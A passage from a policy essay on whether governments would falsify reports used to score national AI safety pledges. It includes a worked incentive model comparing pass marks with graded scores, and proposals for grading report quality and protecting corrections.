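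Governments already show some sign of valuing these rankings. When an index released at a Chinese AI conference in July 2026 placed China second, behind the United States, the state-owned newspaper *China Daily* reported it under the headline *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The coverage shows that a good rank has some publicity value, but not that any official would lie to get one.

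### Why they might not

The strongest reason to doubt that scored pledges would invite false reports is that the stakes are low. Neither the G20 score nor the Hiroshima reports carry a fine. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House accord has no penalty for missing its deadlines either. A Soviet director risked losing a bonus and a Chinese mayor risked losing a promotion, but a minister with a poor AI safety score would probably face only bad headlines.

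But the stakes may not stay low. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some governments already refer to companies' safety frameworks in their reporting rules. Companies wrote those frameworks when little depended on them. If trade or access to advanced chips later depended on national scores, governments would have a much stronger motive to falsify the reports used to produce those scores.

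Governments can also choose easy targets, as the G20 leaders did in New Delhi. Falsification becomes more likely when someone else sets the target, or when a leader has made an ambitious public promise, as Larionov did in Riazan.

When several organizations score the same pledges, a government gains less by deceiving any one of them. If it ranks poorly in one index, it can quote a better rank in another, which is easier and safer than falsifying a report. Rival scorers can also expose a false figure, but only if they collect their own evidence instead of all copying the same government report.

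Whistle-blowers could expose a false report, since engineers at a developer may know about an incident that officials deny. However, companies can deter them from speaking out. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistle-blowing policy reasonable marks but said that the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined it. Staff at a national institute may also be bound by official secrecy.

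Some pledges are easy enough to check that lying about them would be pointless. In January 2027, anyone will be able to ask the six companies that signed the White House accord to name their auditors. A company that refuses will look bad and one that invents an auditor will soon be caught, but hiring an auditor does not by itself make a model safer.

Under present arrangements, countries are more likely to make easy promises and give vague assurances than to invent figures. Deliberate concealment is most likely in incident counts, because whoever reports them can leave out events that few others know about.

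### A pass mark compared with a graded score

Suppose that governments fill in a questionnaire about their oversight of AI developers, which gives each a score from 0 to 100. An international body publishes a list of the countries that reach 80. In the housing office model, a reporter hides a shortfall if

*T* − *x* < √(2(*B* − *pF*)/*c*),

where *T* is now the pass mark of 80 and *x* is the country's true score. Let a place on the list be worth 20 to a government (*B*), the penalty for a false report be 20 (*F*), the chance of an audit that exposes it be 10% (*p*), and *c* be 1. The expected penalty is 2, so the government will hide a shortfall of less than √36, or 6 points. A country with a true score of 75 will report 80.

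Doubling the chance of an audit to 20% lowers the limit only to about 5.7 points, so the same country still lies. It stops lying when the chance exceeds 37.5%.

Now suppose the body publishes each country's score without a pass mark, so that every reported point is worth *b*, like each home in the earlier payment scheme. If the reward of 20 is spread evenly over 100 points, *b* is 0.2. The best lie then adds *b*/*c*, or 0.2 points, to the score. It is worth *b*²/2*c*, or 0.02, which is far below the expected penalty of 2, so every country reports honestly.

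But governments may care more about points than this. If the body ranks countries by score, a small change can move a country several places, as one point moved China up seven places in Doing Business. The table therefore includes a case where each point is worth 3.

| Scoring | Chance of an audit | Report by a country with a true score of 75 | Report by a country with a true score of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
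| Pass mark of 80 | 10% | 80 | 85 |
| Pass mark of 80 | 20% | 80 | 85 |
| Pass mark of 80 | 50% | 75 | 85 |
| Graded, 0.2 per point | 10% | 75 | 85 |
| Graded, 3 per point | 10% | 78 | 88 |
| Graded, 3 per point | 20% | 78 | 88 |
| Graded, 3 per point | 50% | 75 | 85 |

A graded score removes the strong incentive for countries just below a pass mark to falsify their reports, but it gives every country an incentive to do so if each point is valuable enough. Publishing broad results without ranks would keep the value of a point low. It would also make the score less newsworthy, so a publishing body that wants attention may prefer a ranking.

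Clearer questions could help as much as more audits. If vague wording makes answers easier to stretch and lowers *c* from 1 to 0.25, the largest shortfall from the pass mark worth hiding doubles from 6 points to 12. With an audit chance of 10%, a country with a true score of 69 would then report 80. The example assumes that an audit always detects a false answer, which is optimistic for questions such as whether risk is low.

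### Scoring the quality of reports

A scorer could grade how well a government reports instead of how safe its AI industry appears. A government would score well by defining its terms, publishing its methods, listing changes since the previous year and letting outsiders examine the evidence. A complete list of 16 incidents would then raise Country A's score instead of lowering it.

METR provides a useful model by stating whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment of Anthropic contained far more important redactions. Readers can compare the two statements without seeing the secret evidence, and a scorer could mark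 national reports in the same way.

Grading reports may lead officials to put their effort into impressive documents instead of safety. Good reporting also doesn't guarantee good safety. In the Future of Life Institute's index, all nine companies received a higher grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. Combining the two grades would let good reporting make up for poor preparation, so a scorer would do better to publish them separately and avoid calling a reporting grade a safety grade.

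### Protecting corrections

A government that discovers an error in last year's report may have a reason to hide it. Suppose a country in the example above honestly reported 80 and later finds that the true score was 75. If it keeps quiet, its expected penalty is 2, assuming an auditor would treat the uncorrected figure as a false report. If it corrects the report and drops off the list, it loses 20. It will therefore keep quiet, turning an honest error into a falsification.

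The scorer can encourage corrections by penalising a country less for correcting an error than for staying silent about it. It might let the country keep its place in the ranking until the next report, or count a prompt correction in favour of its reporting grade. But if corrections carry no penalty, a government could deliberately file a false report, enjoy the praise and quietly correct it once people had stopped paying attention.

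The scorer could limit such abuse by protecting only corrections that a government makes before it learns of an audit, and by publishing those corrections as prominently as the original score. It could also withdraw protection from governments whose corrections nearly always go in the same direction, as the large corrections to Greece's early deficit figures did.

Scorers and reviewers already make corrections visible. The G20 Research Group can revise its scores, and Gray Swan publishes a log of changes. When Anthropic prepared changes to its February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences. Readers could see what the company claimed before and after the review.

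Protecting corrections to official statistics also requires protecting the officials who make them, as the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou in Greece showed. An official who reports that a country's AI industry is less safe than ministers had claimed could face similar treatment, and an international scorer would have no power to stop it.
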